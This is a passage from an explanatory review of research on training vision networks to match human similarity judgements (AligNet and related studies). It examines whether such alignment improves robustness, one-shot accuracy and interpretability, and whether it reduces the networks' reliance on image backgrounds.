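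| SigLIP, smaller version | Levels, broad | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |

On THINGS, training with the unaligned teacher accounts for about half of the ViT's improvement but only a sixth of the smaller SigLIP's, and it made DINOv2 agree with people less. Most of the gain therefore depends on the human data, except in the ViT, whose agreement with people was close to chance before training.

On the broad triplets, the aligned students exceed the 61.9% agreement between people. This is possible because the human answer is the majority choice of five people, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

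Fitting a model to THINGS can make it look more human-like than it was. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted a linear transform of each of 20 models to the human choices and used each fitted model to generate artificial answers. They then refitted all 20 models to those answers. Even with millions of triplets, the model that produced the answers was the best predictor less than 80% of the time. The teacher's 61.7% is therefore weak evidence that SigLIP organised pictures as people do before the fitting.

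The students' results are stronger evidence because they carried over to other tasks without further fitting. In one task, people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. The ViT's rank correlation with these arrangements rose from 0.06 to 0.75, compared with 0.44 for a student trained from the unaligned teacher.

### Why grouping by kind might weaken the background

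Alignment moved pictures from the same broad category closer together and pictures from different ones further apart. As a result, lizards that the ordinary ViT had placed near plants ended up near other animals. A lizard on a leaf can stay close to a plant only if shared features such as green surroundings outweigh the difference between animal and plant. To match the teacher, the student has to give the greenery less weight or the animal more, and either change makes the background relatively less important.

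Grouping images by the kind of object they show discourages a network from using the background only when objects of the same kind appear against different backgrounds. Moving all fish closer together does not discourage it from using water, since most fish are photographed in water. Grouping may also do little for similar classes, because separating animals from plants doesn't stop a network from using sand to tell a camel from a cow, or water to tell a gull from a sparrow. If AligNet reduces background reliance, the effect should therefore be easier to find on the broad classes of ImageNet-9 than on Waterbirds.

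The unaligned control provides some evidence that the human data reduce reliance on superficial features. Students of the unaligned teacher moved pictures of the same category further apart, apparently because of differences in colour or style. For example, the unaligned student represented two pictures of red pandas quite differently.

To test which student's similarity judgements were closer to people's, the researchers chose 200 pairs of same-category pictures on which the aligned and unaligned students disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of each pair was, ignoring superficial features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned student's similarities and at −0.12 with the unaligned student's. The pairs were extreme cases, and the instructions favoured a student that ignores style. However, the two students differed only in whether their teacher had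 learned from human choices. The test did not vary the background separately.

The changes were also largest in the later layers, so information about the scene may remain in the earlier ones. If some of it reaches the final representation, a classifier that uses that representation can still draw on it.

### One-shot learning, BREEDS and ImageNet-A

To test practical performance, the researchers kept each network fixed and trained a new linear classifier on its representations. With one labelled picture per class, alignment improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set. DINOv2's accuracy on a set of cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its original value.

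Most of this gain came from the teacher and the distillation procedure rather than from the human data. Students of the aligned teacher did better than students of the unaligned one in 80 of 110 combinations, but by a much smaller margin than they did over the original networks. The human data had a large effect on agreement with people and a small, fairly consistent effect on one-shot accuracy.

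BREEDS tests whether a classifier can recognise new varieties of a familiar category. For example, a classifier that learned "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers may have to recognise poodles as dogs. Alignment improved every network's accuracy on all four BREEDS benchmarks, and networks that started with lower accuracy gained more. Even the teacher's base model improved, which the researchers take as a sign that the human data contributed.

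BREEDS is an imperfect test of how a student handles new varieties, because its classes come from ImageNet and AligNet's triplets use the whole ImageNet training set. A student may already have learned from the teacher that poodles resemble Dalmatians. BREEDS is also a poor test of background reliance. Poodles and Dalmatians both appear on lawns and sofas, so a classifier that links those places with dogs could still do well on the new breeds.

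The largest gain on ImageNet-A, 9.5 points, was for CapPa, a network that had learned to write captions. The supplement gives average changes over all the networks on several versions of ImageNet:

| Test set | What it contains | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that mislead networks | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with noise, blur and similar damage | 1.8 |
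| ImageNet ReaL | Ordinary photographs with corrected labels | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 1.4 |

The gain is largest on ImageNet-A, which would fit a fall in background reliance, since some of its photographs show objects in unusual places. But others are hard for different reasons, and better representations of broad categories such as animals and vehicles could help with those too. Despite the average gains, SigLIP networks became slightly worse on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and for the newer SigLIP2 the effect across these test sets was negligible or negative.

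The supplement also compares an aligned ViT with an ordinary ViT from an outside survey. The aligned ViT scores 15.2% on ImageNet-A, and the ordinary one scores 11.3%. On ImageNet-C they score 72.3 and 34.3, and this 38-point difference is hard to reconcile with the average gain of 1.8. These two scores probably come from different networks or scoring methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of alignment. The comparison also has no ObjectNet score for the aligned networks, although ObjectNet varies the setting more deliberately than the other test sets.

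The paper reports no results with the unaligned teacher for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so the improvements there may come from the human judgements, from SigLIP's knowledge or from the choice of triplets. Because the human data added little to one-shot accuracy, it would be risky to credit the human judgements with all 9.5 points.

### Other kinds of similarity

People can judge similarity by appearance as well as by kind. NIGHTS, the dataset used to train an image-similarity measure called DreamSim, contains 20,000 sets of computer-generated pictures. Each set has a reference picture and two variations. All three show roughly the same thing but differ in layout, pose, colour or number of objects, and people chose the variation that looked more like the reference.

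Researchers fine-tuned CLIP, DINO and other networks on these choices, penalising a network unless the chosen variation was closer to the reference than the other one by a set margin. The networks became better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, at estimating depth in 27 of 36 and at outlining objects in 16 of 20. They became worse at some tasks with natural photographs that they had previously done well. Such judgements could increase background reliance, because two pictures with the same layout and colours often share a background.

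Networks can also learn human-like similarities without training on human judgements. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs but replaced the 1,000 labels with as few as two. To make the labels, they found the main directions in which CLIP's representations of the photographs vary and split the photographs in half along each one. Three splits give 2³ = 8 classes.

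A simple CNN trained on these eight classes matched human similarity judgements in THINGS better than any pretrained network in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, but the comparison did not include AligNet's students. For 82% of the objects, the CNN was closer to people than the same network trained on 1,000 classes. About 10,000 photographs with broad labels were enough to beat 1,000-class training on the full set. Classes based on raw pixel values did not have this effect, so the broad classes have to be meaningful.

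Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these classes also brought the network closer to human judgements than training on 1,000 classes did. But a network can often tell indoor objects from outdoor ones by detecting walls or sky. Training can therefore make a network more human-like by this measure while rewarding it for using the background. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether their network used the background.

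Human similarity judgements also change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) shows this with triplets that come with a reference picture. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, with a deer as the reference, people picked the canoe as the odd one out, grouping the dog with the horse. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog, grouping the two vehicles. Letting the reference picture adjust the similarities improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%, and also helped AligNet's networks. People group pictures in many ways, including animals with their habitats, and one fixed set of distances cannot capture them all.

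### No background swap on the aligned networks

Nobody appears to have published a background swap, a Waterbirds result or a saliency comparison for AligNet's networks. Waterbirds would be a simple place to start comparing networks before and after alignment, because an image encoder paired with a text encoder can classify the birds without training on the dataset. Zaazou and Thomas report that an ordinary CLIP model used this way classifies 75.3% of the pictures correctly on average, but only 47.2% in its worst group.

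The aligned networks are public, so others could run the test on ImageNet-9 as well. The test would need three versions of the same network: the original, one taught by the unaligned teacher and one taught by the aligned teacher. If all three received a new last layer trained on the same photographs, a smaller background gap with the aligned teacher than with the unaligned one would suggest that the human judgements reduced it. The accuracies on matching and random backgrounds would show whether the gap shrank because the network did better on random backgrounds or because it did worse on matching ones. Comparing the three networks' saliency maps could then show whether the maps change along with the gap, which they did not always do for networks trained on masks or with the neural harmonizer.

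The closest work on saliency, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), concerns how easily people can interpret a network's internal features. The researchers showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it responded. The participants then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, a ViT trained on labels scored 86, and four newer networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Networks whose similarities matched people's broad categories tended to have features that were easier to locate.

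The study tested only six networks, none of them trained on human similarity judgements. The two networks trained on labels were among the easiest to interpret, yet networks of that type had some of the lowest agreement with people on AligNet's broad triplets, so the link between alignment and interpretability may depend on how researchers measure alignment. A related conference paper, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), found no such link for fine-grained similarity, on which all the networks already agreed well with people. A feature that is easy to locate may also be in the background rather than on the object. For example, people could learn to locate a feature that responds to snow very accurately, and a classifier could still use that feature to recognise wolves.
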